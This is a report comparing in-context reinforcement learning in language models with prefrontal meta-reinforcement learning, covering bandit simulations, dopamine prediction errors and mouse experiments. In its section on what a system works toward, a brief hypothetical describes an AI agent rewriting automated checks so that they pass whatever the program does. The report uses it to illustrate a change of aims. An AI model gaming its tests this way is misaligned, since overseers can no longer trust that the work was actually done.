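# In-context reinforcement learning in language models compared with prefrontal meta-reinforcement learning

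## Slow and fast learning in brains and language models: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. In both animals and artificial neural networks, it seems to happen at two speeds. A slow process changes the network's connections over many tasks, and a fast process lets them learn a new task within minutes or within a single conversation. One theory in neuroscience holds that the slow process creates the fast one in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that takes part in planning and flexible choice. The behavior of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, looks much the same, but how similar the underlying processes are is an open question.

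Suppose a trained language model has to make 24 out of the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. It makes five attempts, then receives all five with their scores before making a sixth. The sixth is often better than the first, although nobody has retrained the model. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) ran this procedure for 50 rounds on 100 such puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also supplied the scores. The model solved 90% of the puzzles at some point in the 50 rounds, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and a perfect checker picked the best.

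In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported on monkeys that had long practice at a game in which one of two objects hides food. When shown two new objects, a monkey guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on.

Something changed in the model between the first attempt and the sixth, and in the monkey between the first trial and the second. Each must hold a trace of which choice was rewarded. That trace could be in the network's connections or in the activity passing through them.

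### Reward, value and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent that is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected total reward.

Rewards often come late, so many learning methods also estimate the value of a state, which is the reward the agent can expect from there onward. Distant rewards usually count for less. In symbols, V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …], where r is reward, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

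The estimates improve through the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Say a thirsty monkey hears an unfamiliar tone and then gets 10 drops of juice. It expected none, so the error is +10. If the learning rate is 0.1, the expectation rises by a tenth of the error, so the monkey now expects 1 drop after the tone. The next time, the error is 9 and the expectation rises to 1.9. After many repetitions, the monkey expects close to 10 drops and the error when the juice arrives is close to zero. If no juice then follows the tone, the error is about −10.

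Temporal-difference learning, a fuller version of the rule, also includes changes in expected future reward in the error: δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t). For a trained monkey, the tone itself now produces a positive error, because the monkey goes from expecting nothing in particular to expecting 10 drops of juice.

Recordings from the midbrain match this arithmetic quite well. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) describes how neurons there that release the chemical messenger dopamine fire a brief burst at an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they fire the burst at the cue instead, and their firing drops below its resting rate when the expected reward does not come. On the standard account, these bursts and dips carry the prediction error to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. The extra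 dopamine from an unexpected reward strengthens connections that were active just before it arrived, so the animal becomes more likely to respond the same way to the same situation.

There is also causal evidence, since mice learn to press a lever when the press triggers a flash of light that makes their dopamine neurons fire. The fit is imperfect, however, because the dopamine response to a fully predicted reward disappears in monkeys but typically not in mice. Bech and colleagues say that many details of the hypothesis need further work.

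### Weights and activations

In the standard account, learning changes the strength of connections. A neural network consists of units that send signals to one another, and the strength of each connection between units is called its weight. Training changes the weights, which otherwise stay fixed. Activations are the temporary values that the units compute while the network runs. In a brain, the strengths of synapses correspond to weights, and the firing of neurons corresponds to activations.

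Activations can also carry a record of past rewards. In a recurrent network, the units' output feeds back into them, so a reward on one trial can leave a pattern of activity that affects the choice on the next. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) set out the theory discussed here in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They treat the prefrontal cortex, together with the connected parts of the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and thalamus, as a recurrent network. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex encode recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, which is roughly what a reinforcement learner needs to track. This was the puzzle they started from, because the brain therefore appears to have two complete systems for learning from reward, one that works through synapses and another that works through ongoing activity. They propose that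 dopamine trains the prefrontal network until its activity can do the learning by itself.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which have no such loop. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The text available to it at that moment is its context. Information moves between tokens only through an operation called attention, which *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes in terms of three lists of numbers for each token. The query represents the information that would be useful at this position, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value holds the content it can pass on. (This "value" is unrelated to expected reward.) The network compares the current query with the keys of the tokens so far and mixes their values in proportion to the match. A score written beside the third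 attempt at the puzzle can therefore affect what the model writes during its sixth.

To process each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The software keeps these in a key-value cache, which grows by one entry per token in every layer, to avoid computing them again at every step. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, a 2026 paper, argues that the cache is a computational shortcut rather than a store of what the model has learned. It reports that the model produced identical tokens when the cache was removed and everything was recomputed from the same text. Whatever the model gained from its five scored attempts therefore depends on the fixed weights and the text in its context, and is lost if the attempts are deleted from that context.

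Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, which uses no reward, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, which comes later, the model writes responses. A person, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

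### Outer loops and inner loops

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn new tasks. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, and a robot that learned each one from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. Its makers therefore train it across many kitchens so that it learns how to get to know a new one, including where to look for the pots and how to remember where it found the spices.

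The outer loop is the slow training across kitchens, and the inner loop is the quick adaptation within one kitchen. Beck and colleagues treat a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function f that maps experience from a task to a policy. Engineers usually write f by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning, f has adjustable parameters θ, and the outer loop searches for the θ that gives the highest expected reward, averaged over tasks, when f does the learning. But the outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training, and the resulting inner loop may do badly on tasks unlike those used in training.

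Under this definition, the inner loop can change a network's weights or run in its activations. In one popular method, which *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses as its example, the inner loop is ordinary gradient learning and changes weights, as the outer loop does. The prefrontal theory requires the outer loop to set the weights of a recurrent network and the inner loop to run in its activations. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that this kind of inner loop can have very different properties from the algorithm that trained it.

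In the monkey, the theory's outer loop is dopamine-driven changes to synapses over hundreds of pairs of objects, and its inner loop is prefrontal firing during a single pair. In a language model, the natural candidates are training for the outer loop and processing of the context for the inner loop. The outer loops match only loosely, because the theory's outer loop learns from reward, while most of a language model's training is next-token prediction.

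### In-context reinforcement learning

Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the inner loop of such a model in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary policy chooses an action based on the current state, while this policy also uses a context, such as the record of earlier actions and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed, so if performance improves as the record grows, the improvement must come from the record. Their usual hypothesis is that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in its forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output.

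They use "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include imitation. That is too broad for a comparison with dopamine and the prefrontal cortex, where reward is supposed to drive the learning. This report therefore uses "in-context reinforcement learning" to mean improvement from rewards recorded in a model's context, with the weights unchanged.

In-context reinforcement learning differs from the more familiar ability to learn a task from worked examples in the prompt. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by what the context contains. Worked examples are questions that someone has supplied with correct answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the context contains questions, the model's own answers and the reward for each answer. One of the paper's tasks is to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories.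 A worked example shows the right category for its message, whereas a reward of "wrong" rules out one category and leaves 76. The model therefore has to try other categories and treat its own failures differently from its successes.

A model that improves when its prompt contains earlier attempts and their scores may not be learning from the scores, since it might improve just by imitating the attempts. One way to check is to keep the attempts and falsify the scores. Monea and colleagues found that this removed nearly all the gain, but *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that it made little difference in six small and mid-sized models. So the improvement in the opening example is real, but calling it "reinforcement learning" requires separate evidence that it depends on the scores.

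### The frozen-weights test

Researchers can test whether a system learns in its weights or its activations by fixing the weights and checking whether it still learns. If it does, the learning is in the activations. Wang and colleagues trained their simulated prefrontal network on a series of choice problems, then fixed its weights and gave it new problems, which it still learned.

Weights are easy to freeze on a computer. The experimenter skips the step that updates them and can confirm afterwards that none of them changed. Language models normally run this way, so a conversation with a chatbot is usually a frozen-weights test. But the test shows only where the learning happens, not whether it depends on the scores. A model that copied its earlier attempts regardless of their scores would also pass.

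Nobody can hold all of an animal's synapses fixed while its neurons go on firing normally. Synapses change through several mechanisms and in many brain regions at once, and some of these changes may be fast enough to matter within a single task. If so, the distinction between weights and activations becomes less clear.

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest equivalent so far, in mice, to training a network and then freezing its weights. The team gave neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, a protein that responds to light by blocking CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need to strengthen. The light stops new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact, so the team could let a mouse learn a skill and then block further change. For comparison, they used an artificial network whose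 weights were actually fixed during each session of 500 trials.

The light blocks only one mechanism of plasticity in one brain area, so a mouse that keeps learning under it might be relying on the activity of its orbitofrontal neurons or on synapses in the striatum that the light doesn't affect. In an artificial network, researchers can freeze every weight, so any learning that continues must come from the network's activity.

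### What a system works toward

Learning from reward can change an agent's beliefs about how to reach its goal, and it can also change the goal itself. For example, an agent built on a language model might be repairing a program when its first search tool keeps returning errors. If a second tool works and the agent uses that one from then on, its beliefs about how to repair the program have changed, but its goal is still to repair it.

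Suppose next that the agent receives a score after each attempt, based on a set of automatic checks. At first it tries to make the program work. Later it starts to rewrite the checks so that they pass whatever the program does, even when it could easily repair the program. This is motivation-relevant adaptation, a change in which outcomes a system's behaviour is directed at, rather than in its beliefs about how to reach them. Animals show the same contrast. A thirsty mouse that discovers that the left spout gives more water has changed its beliefs about how to get water. When it has drunk its fill and goes looking for food, the outcome it seeks has changed.

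A single observation rarely shows whether an agent's beliefs or its aims have changed. An agent that starts tampering with the checks may have cared only about the score all along and just learned how to raise it, which would be a change of belief. To tell which changed, an observer has to test the agent before and after the supposed change, in situations where the possible aims call for different actions. Either kind of change could in principle happen in training or during a conversation, so this distinction is separate from the one between weights and activations.

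The evidence below is grouped by type because each type can answer only part of the question. Simulations can show that training on reward can produce a fast learning process in a network's activity. To find out whether a monkey's brain contains such a process, we need recordings and interventions in living animals. For a language model, we need experiments on its behaviour, internal workings and training.

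## Simulations of a prefrontal network trained by dopamine

Recurrent networks could learn with fixed weights well before anyone connected the idea with dopamine. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published a method in which a network worked through a long series of related prediction problems, receiving at each step the correct answer to the previous one. After enough of these problems, it could learn a new one without further changing its weights. An animal looking for food has a harder task because it finds out only whether its choice led to food, not what the correct choice was.

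*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) later replaced the correct answer with a reward. Each used ordinary reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on many related tasks. At every step, the network received its last action and the reward that followed. In both papers, the trained networks could learn new tasks from reward alone, with their weights fixed.

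The theory that Wang and colleagues published in 2018 applies this result to the brain. It has three premises: the prefrontal network is recurrent; dopamine carries a reward prediction error that adjusts the network's synapses by a "model-free" rule, which reinforces rewarded actions and does no planning; and animals face a stream of related tasks, so they repeatedly have to work out which version of a task they are in. All three were already familiar in neuroscience, but Wang and colleagues newly claimed that together they are enough to produce a second, faster learning algorithm.

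### The network and its training

The simulated prefrontal network is made of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, 48 of them in most of the simulations. An LSTM unit copies its contents forward by default, so unlike an ordinary recurrent unit, it doesn't have to learn how to hold on to a value. It learns when to erase its contents, let in new input or release output.

At each step the network receives the current observation, its last action and its last reward. It produces a probability for each available action and an estimate of the value of the current state. Training uses an actor-critic algorithm, in which the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. After each stretch of experience, the algorithm changes the weights θ according to

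Δθ ∝ δ(t)∇log π(a(t)|s(t)) + β₁δ(t)∇V(s(t)) + β₂∇H(π), where δ(t) = R(t) − V(s(t)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that would raise a quantity fastest. R(t) is the discounted reward over the steps that followed, plus the estimated value of the state where those steps ended. So δ(t), which dopamine supplies in the theory, is the prediction error of the previous section, usually computed over more than one step. When δ(t) is positive, the first term raises the probability of the action just taken and the second raises the value estimate; when it is negative, both fall. H measures how evenly the network spreads its choices, and the last term stops the network from settling on one action too early. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

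Each training episode presents a new version of the task. The software resets the network's activity at the start of each episode, so only the weights carry information from one episode to the next. During testing, the experimenters also hold the weights fixed.

The pressure to learn quickly comes from what the training rewards, not from the formula itself. Duan and colleagues let a network visit the same randomly generated maze twice and trained it on the total reward from both visits. This favors exploring efficiently on the first visit and remembering where the target was, since both increase the total. On new mazes, the average successful path fell from 52 steps on the first visit to 39 on the second, although the network sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. One network does both the slow and the fast learning, so the separation into an inner and an outer stage is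 theoretical, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

### A two-armed bandit by hand

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and has to learn their reward probabilities by trying them. Suppose there are two arms, each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and each arm's reward probability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Before the first pull, each arm has an expected reward of 1/2.

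The player pulls the left arm and it pays. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability density at each possible payout probability p by the chance of a reward at that probability, which is p. The density was flat, so after normalization it becomes 2p, and its mean is ∫p·2p dp from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. More generally, an arm that has paid n times in t pulls has an expected payoff of (n + 1)/(t + 2).

After a reward on the left arm, how likely the player should think a reward is on the right arm depends on how the task's probabilities were generated. If the two probabilities are independent, the estimate for the right arm stays at 1/2. If they always sum to one, it falls to 1/3.

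| Experience so far | Left arm | Right arm, if independent | Right arm, if the two sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left paid once | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Left failed once | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Left paid 3 times in 5 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 3/7 |

The two kinds of task also call for different amounts of exploration. In the last row, a player with independent arms and plenty of pulls left should try the right arm, because it could be excellent. If the probabilities sum to one, the five pulls of the left arm have also given the player information about the right arm, and trying it would add nothing extra.

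In the 2016 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 bandits with independent arms, each lasting 100 pulls. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the networks on 300 new bandits. They measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. The networks had less regret than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, a strategy designed to be optimal for independent arms. These results are for the best five of 100 training configurations, which the team selected using half of the test bandits and scored on the other half. When the team removed the reward input, performance fell to chance, so the networks were learning from reward.

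Other networks were trained on linked arms, whose reward probabilities summed to one. On new problems of the same kind, they did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms, but this training hurt their performance on independent arms. In the 2018 paper, a network trained on linked arms also found the better arm sooner than one trained on independent arms when the reward probabilities were 0.25 and 0.75. Both networks' weights were fixed during this test, so the assumption that the arms are linked must be stored in the weights, while the results of the current pulls are stored in the activity.

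The learned strategy can also include giving up immediate reward for information. One task had ten ordinary arms, of which one gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1, and an eleventh arm that never gave more than 1 but whose reward indicated which arm gave 5. Pulling an ordinary arm at random earned 1.4 on average, and pulling the informative arm earned only 0.55. With five pulls available, the trained network pulled the informative arm once and the 5-point arm from then on. Thompson sampling, even with the correct prior, only searched through the ordinary arms.

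### Why training on many tasks approximates Bayesian inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training can lead these networks to give Bayesian answers even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into them. It begins with a network that only has to predict what comes next.

The network is trained on experience from randomly chosen tasks and is never told directly which task it has. A left arm that pays 90% of the time is nine times as likely to pay on the first pull as one that pays 10% of the time. Among all the training problems in which the left arm paid on the first pull, it pays on the second pull in two-thirds of cases. The network has seen the same thing in all these problems, so it has to make the same prediction in each, and the prediction with the lowest average penalty is 2/3. The network reached this answer, which is also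 the one given by Bayes' rule, just by fitting its training data.

The same argument applies to any history, which gives

P(next outcome | history) = Σ P(m | history) × P(next outcome | m, history),

where the sum runs over the tasks m that occur in training. Each task makes its own prediction, and the prediction counts for more the better that task fits the history. The prior is simply how often each task came up in training.

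The network's activity needs to keep only the information from the history that matters for prediction. For a coin with an unknown bias, this is the number of heads and tails, since their order is irrelevant. Ortega and colleagues trained a 20-unit network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its activity. The states formed nearly the same grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

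According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the result holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent the Bayesian strategy and training finds the best possible weights. Both conditions seem to be nearly met in small problems. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network in *RL²* earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, however, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy directly, it matched that strategy's score. The network was therefore flexible enough, but the reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find the right weights. If dopamine does train the prefrontal cortex, that training may also fail to find them.

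Choosing actions is also harder to learn than predicting, because the best actions are unknown in advance and the network's choices determine what it observes. Experiments suggest that the result often carries over to choosing actions. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayesian agents on prediction and bandit tasks. The two behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), researchers have confirmed near-optimal performance in transformers as well as LSTMs, so recurrence doesn't seem essential.

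The network's inference is Bayesian only relative to its training tasks. A network trained on linked arms will keep drawing conclusions about the right arm from pulls of the left, even when the arms are independent. Its inference is also not guaranteed to be Bayesian for histories unlike those in training, including longer ones.

### Simulated experiments on choice and learning

Wang and colleagues simulated six sets of findings from animals and people. For each, they trained networks on the experimental task or variants of it, fixed the weights, and compared the networks' behavior and activity with published data. They looked for the same qualitative patterns and didn't tune the model to match the data numerically.

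One simulation addressed why prefrontal neurons keep track of choices and rewards, the question that prompted the theory. In the original experiments, monkeys looked at one of two targets to get juice. In the simulated version, a target became more likely to give a reward the longer it went unchosen. With a baseline chance of 0.1, the chance rises to 0.27 after two trials without being chosen. A good strategy is to divide choices between the targets roughly in proportion to what each has yielded, and monkeys do so. The network did the same after about 15,000 training episodes, even at baseline chances left out of training. Its units encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value of the options, as neurons in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex do. The team had not built in a code for any of these, but a network needs to keep them in its activity to choose well on this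 task.

Timothy Behrens and colleagues gave people two options whose payoffs were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. People learned faster when payoffs were volatile, putting more weight on recent outcomes, which is sensible because old information goes out of date sooner. The simulated task had a stable stretch of 100 trials and another 100 in which the better option switched every 25 trials. The network's learning rate, estimated by fitting the simple updating rule of the previous section to its choices, was higher in volatile stretches, as it is in people, and 37% of the units tracked whether payoffs were currently volatile.

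The network was trained with a constant learning rate of 0.00005, but the learning rates in its behavior were orders of magnitude larger and changed with the circumstances. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, since the training rate scales changes to weights and the behavioral rate scales changes to an expected payoff. Still, the comparison supports a central claim of the theory, that the inner algorithm can be very different from the one that created it.

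The third simulation addressed a problem for the standard account of dopamine. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues showed monkeys a target on the left or the right. Only one of the two earned juice at any time, and the roles switched without warning. Once a monkey had discovered a switch from one target, its dopamine neurons also changed their response to the other target, before the monkey had experienced any change there. A rule that updates only the value of what the animal has just tried can't produce this effect. The model produces it because the value estimate in δ(t) comes from the recurrent network, whose activity tracks which target is currently rewarded. The monkeys' dopamine response was weaker for inferred changes than for experienced ones, a difference the model didn't show. Recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that can suppress dopamine neurons, were closer to the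 model.

### Behavior that looks like planning

The two-step task is supposed to distinguish planning from simple reinforcement. Action A leads to room 1 on 80% of trials and to room 2 on 20%, and action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose an animal chooses A, ends up in room 2, the less likely room, and gets a reward. Simple reinforcement makes it more likely to repeat A, whereas an animal that uses a model of the task will switch to B, since B usually leads to room 2. Rats and people typically show signs of the second pattern.

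The network did the same after 10,000 training episodes, even though the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Its prediction errors also closely matched those of a planning algorithm that knew the structure of the task (r² = 0.89). The team then took the model-free algorithm's errors and removed the part they shared with the planner's. The remainder explained almost none of the variation in the network's errors (r² < 0.000001). Both figures come from one of the eight networks the team trained. Brain imaging in people has found reward prediction errors in the striatum that similarly reflect the task's structure.

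The network may not be planning, because it could make the same choices as a planner without looking ahead. Suppose it starts out undecided about which room is the good one. A single reward in room 2 raises the probability that room 2 is the good room from 0.5 to 0.9. If we ignore the occasional swaps, action B now has an expected payoff of 0.69 and action A has 0.31. The network could hold that probability in its activity and have a trained habit of choosing B whenever it is high.

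Wang and colleagues raised this possibility in 2016 and suspected that their network worked roughly this way. The 2018 paper adds an analysis of how rewards and transitions from several trials back affect the current choice, and argues that the pattern rules out one model-free alternative. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that the activity of such networks acts as a belief state, a running estimate of which hidden version of the task the network faces. Their experiments support this, and they think it helps to explain the apparently model-based results. On this reading, the network uses the structure of the task, but training has already put that structure into its weights, so it need not simulate the consequences of each action when it chooses.

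### Harlow's monkeys

The simulations so far alternate between a few versions of one task, so the network might merely be recognizing which version it is in. Harlow's experiment is a better test of learning because the objects are always new. According to Medin (1972), Harlow gave his monkeys 344 problems in all.

In the simulated version, two unfamiliar photographs appeared on a virtual screen and the network turned its gaze toward one. The same pair appeared for six trials, with the left and right positions shuffled. By the end of training, successful networks chose correctly from the second trial on, with fixed weights and photographs they had never seen. Networks trained on a version in which the unrewarded photograph changed on every trial did equally well. This suggests that the networks had linked a particular new picture to reward rather than using a simpler trick.

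Only 14 of the 50 networks reached maximal performance, and the published learning curve averages those 14. The networks also needed far more practice than the monkeys. Training ran for about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies of the task, with one pair of photographs per episode. During some of this training, the networks were learning to process images and aim their gaze, which monkeys can do before the experiment starts. But even after rising above chance, the successful networks took a median of 4,875 more episodes to reach their best performance. The simulation therefore reproduces the monkeys' final performance and the shape of their improvement, but not the amount of experience they needed.

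### Two roles for dopamine

In these simulations the network receives the last reward directly as a number. A brain would need an equivalent signal, and the taste of juice might be enough. Wang and colleagues also consider the possibility that dopamine itself carries the information. If so, bursts and dips in dopamine would change the prefrontal network's synapses over many tasks. Within a single task, the same bursts and dips would provide the network with information about the last reward, and it would learn through changes in its activity.

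They tested whether this could work by giving the network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. It behaved much as before on all five tasks described above. They then turned to an experiment in which Colin Stopper and colleagues had overridden dopamine signals in rats. The rats chose between a lever that reliably gave a small reward and a risky one that sometimes gave a large reward. Suppressing dopamine when the large reward arrived made the rats choose the risky lever less often, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave no reward made them choose it more often.

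In the simulated task, the safe arm gave a reward of 1 and the risky arm gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.125. To imitate suppressing dopamine, the experimenters subtracted 4 from the error signal whenever the risky arm gave a reward, which made the large reward look like no reward. To imitate triggering dopamine, they added 1 whenever the risky arm gave nothing. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' did. Its weights were fixed throughout, so the false signal could only have worked by changing the network's activity.

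This result makes the causal evidence for the standard account harder to interpret. When an animal comes to prefer an action that experimenters have paired with dopamine, the usual conclusion is that dopamine strengthened the relevant synapses. The simulation shows that the same change in preference can occur without synaptic change if the network has already learned to use dopamine as information about reward. Behavior alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations, so an experimenter would have to manipulate dopamine in a trained animal while preventing its synapses from changing.

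### What the simulations can and cannot establish

The simulations make a good case that the three premises are sufficient. The network had no built-in mechanism for detecting volatility, inferring the value of an untried target or using the structure of the two-step task. All three abilities came from one architecture, one learning rule and a suitable set of training tasks. This counts against the view that each ability needs a special-purpose mechanism, as earlier models of changing learning rates had proposed.

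The simulations show that this mechanism could produce the observed behavior, but they don't show that the brain uses it. The team chose findings that were already in the literature, and rival models can explain some of them too. In one family of models, for example, the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus represents the hidden state of the task and passes it to the dopamine system, which would also produce the inferred-value effect. DeepMind's announcement of the theory claimed more than the simulations support. In it, Wang and colleagues wrote that they had demonstrated that the key ingredients of meta-reinforcement learning "also exist in the brain". But the evidence for those ingredients came from earlier neuroscience, and the 2018 paper contains no new experimental data.

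The outer loop is probably the least realistic part of the model. In the update formula, δ(t) is a single number that dopamine could plausibly broadcast. But it multiplies a gradient that is different for every weight, and the software computes these gradients by working backwards through 100 or more time steps. The theory doesn't explain how a brain would compute them. Most of the simulations also treat the prefrontal cortex as a single uniform network, whereas the real one has regions with different connections and apparently different functions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out a lot of anatomy and physiology, and suggest repeating the simulations with a more detailed model of the loop between the cortex and the striatum.

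### Predictions

The 2018 paper makes two predictions that experimenters could test by intervention. First, if dopamine trains the prefrontal network to behave as though it had a model of the task, then disrupting dopamine bursts early in training should impair the development of that behavior in tasks like the two-step task and Harlow's. The standard view, that dopamine and the prefrontal cortex run separate learning systems, gives less reason to expect early disruption to have this effect. Second, dopamine neurons in the model get their apparent knowledge of task structure from the prefrontal value estimate, so damaging or inactivating the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected with it, should abolish the structure-sensitive part of the dopamine signal.

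The paper also suggests using the activity of trained networks to predict neural activity in animals performing the same tasks. It adds that fast learning might be confined to certain circuits, because in the simulations it emerges only when a network receives information about recent actions and rewards and can retain it for long enough. The loop through the dorsal prefrontal cortex seems to meet both conditions, while loops that serve movement and sensation may not, although the paper doesn't rule them out.

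The theory also implies that, once training is complete, an animal should be able to keep learning from reward even if its prefrontal synapses stop changing. This prediction is closer to the frozen-weights test, and Hattori and colleagues set out to test it in mice.

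## Experiments on animals and people

The simulated prefrontal network learned slowly through its weights and quickly through its activity, and the researchers who built it could be sure of this because they controlled both. Hattori and colleagues looked for the same two kinds of learning in mice. They trained mice on a choice task for several weeks, blocking the strengthening of synapses in some animals and briefly silencing neurons in others. Both interventions targeted the orbitofrontal cortex, whose neurons encode value and connect in both directions with the midbrain's dopamine neurons.

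### A task with unannounced reversals

A thirsty mouse waits about two seconds for a tone and then licks one of two spouts. On each trial, the software loads water into one spout with probability 0.6 and into the other with probability 0.1 (in some stretches, 0.525 and 0.175). The better side changes every 60 to 80 trials without any signal, so the mouse has to work out which side is better from its recent rewards.

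A loaded spout stays loaded until the mouse licks it, so the chance of finding water at the poor spout rises while the mouse ignores it. After eight trials, the chance reaches 0.61, slightly more than the 0.6 at the rich spout. The best strategy is to stay mostly at the rich spout and check the poor one occasionally.

To measure how much the mice relied on past rewards, the team fitted an equation to the choices in each session:

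ln[P(left)/P(right)] = Σ βᵢ·rewardᵢ + Σ κᵢ·choiceᵢ + b,

where the sums run over the previous five trials. The term rewardᵢ is +1 if the mouse got water on the left i trials ago, −1 if it got water on the right, and 0 if it got none. The term choiceᵢ is +1 for a left choice and −1 for a right choice, and b is a constant preference for one side. If every β is zero, the mouse ignores its rewards. If the βs are large and positive, it follows them closely and soon changes sides after a reversal. The βs grew over the weeks of training, which means that the mice were learning how to learn from reward.

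The recurrent networks the team trained for comparison had simpler units than the LSTM units of the original simulations, with no gates to protect stored values. After 300 sessions, their choices still came to follow recent rewards too. Keeping the weights fixed within each session makes a network more likely to learn through changes in its activity. Hattori and colleagues point out that networks whose weights change on every trial learn to use those weight changes instead. A mouse's synapses can change at any time, so we can't tell from the networks which method a mouse uses.

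### Blocking plasticity in learners and experts

The team first checked that the light-activated protein described earlier worked. In slices of orbitofrontal cortex, stimulated synapses normally swell as they strengthen, but they did not swell while the light was on. The light didn't change how the neurons fired.

Five mice with the protein and five littermates without it then had 30 training sessions, with the light on for three seconds after every choice. The person training them didn't know which mice had the protein. The two groups did equally well for the first five days. From day 6, the mice with blocked plasticity chose the better side less often than the others and gave less weight to recent rewards. The block slowed their learning but didn't stop it, so some of their progress must have come from other brain areas or from changes the light didn't prevent.

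Five more mice learned the task with their plasticity intact. Each trained for at least 17 days, until its reliance on past rewards had been stable for a week. The team then blocked plasticity on every other day, giving ten days with the block and ten without. The block had no detectable effect on the mice's performance or on the weight they gave to recent rewards. They still adjusted to reversals as they had before.

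Silencing the neurons, by contrast, did affect trained mice. In six mice, light activated inhibitory neurons that quieted the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. The silencing lasted from shortly after one choice until just before the next, on about 13% of trials, chosen at random. On those trials the mice largely stopped using their reward history and relied instead on a preference for one side, so their choices didn't become more random. The same light had no significant effect in five mice whose inhibitory neurons didn't respond to it.

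Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex had only a brief effect, and on the next few trials the mice mostly used their reward history again. This is weak evidence against the idea that the orbitofrontal cortex alone does the fast learning. If the record of past rewards existed only in the firing of its neurons, silencing them for several seconds should have erased it, and the mice would have had to rebuild it. Either some neurons kept firing or the record also existed elsewhere. Hattori and colleagues think that other regions help to maintain values. Trained mice therefore need orbitofrontal activity to choose based on past rewards, but they may not store the record of those rewards there.

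### How close this comes to freezing the weights

The mouse experiment follows the steps of the frozen-weights test more closely than older methods such as lesions can, because destroying an area removes what it has already learned along with its ability to learn more. The untrained mice serve as a control. The same light in the same area slowed their learning, so it's unlikely that the expert mice kept learning just because the light had no effect.

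The experiment found no effect in experts, but five mice are too few to rule out a modest one. The conclusion also depends on comparing this experiment with another, even though one compared groups of mice and the other compared days within each mouse. Finally, the light didn't affect the striatum or other forms of plasticity, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases, so the result doesn't refute the standard account.

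The mice also faced the same two spouts throughout, with only four combinations of reward probabilities, whereas Harlow's monkeys always got new objects. Nobody manipulated dopamine in these experiments, so they support the claim that slow learning requires changes at orbitofrontal synapses, but not the theory's further claim that dopamine drives those changes.

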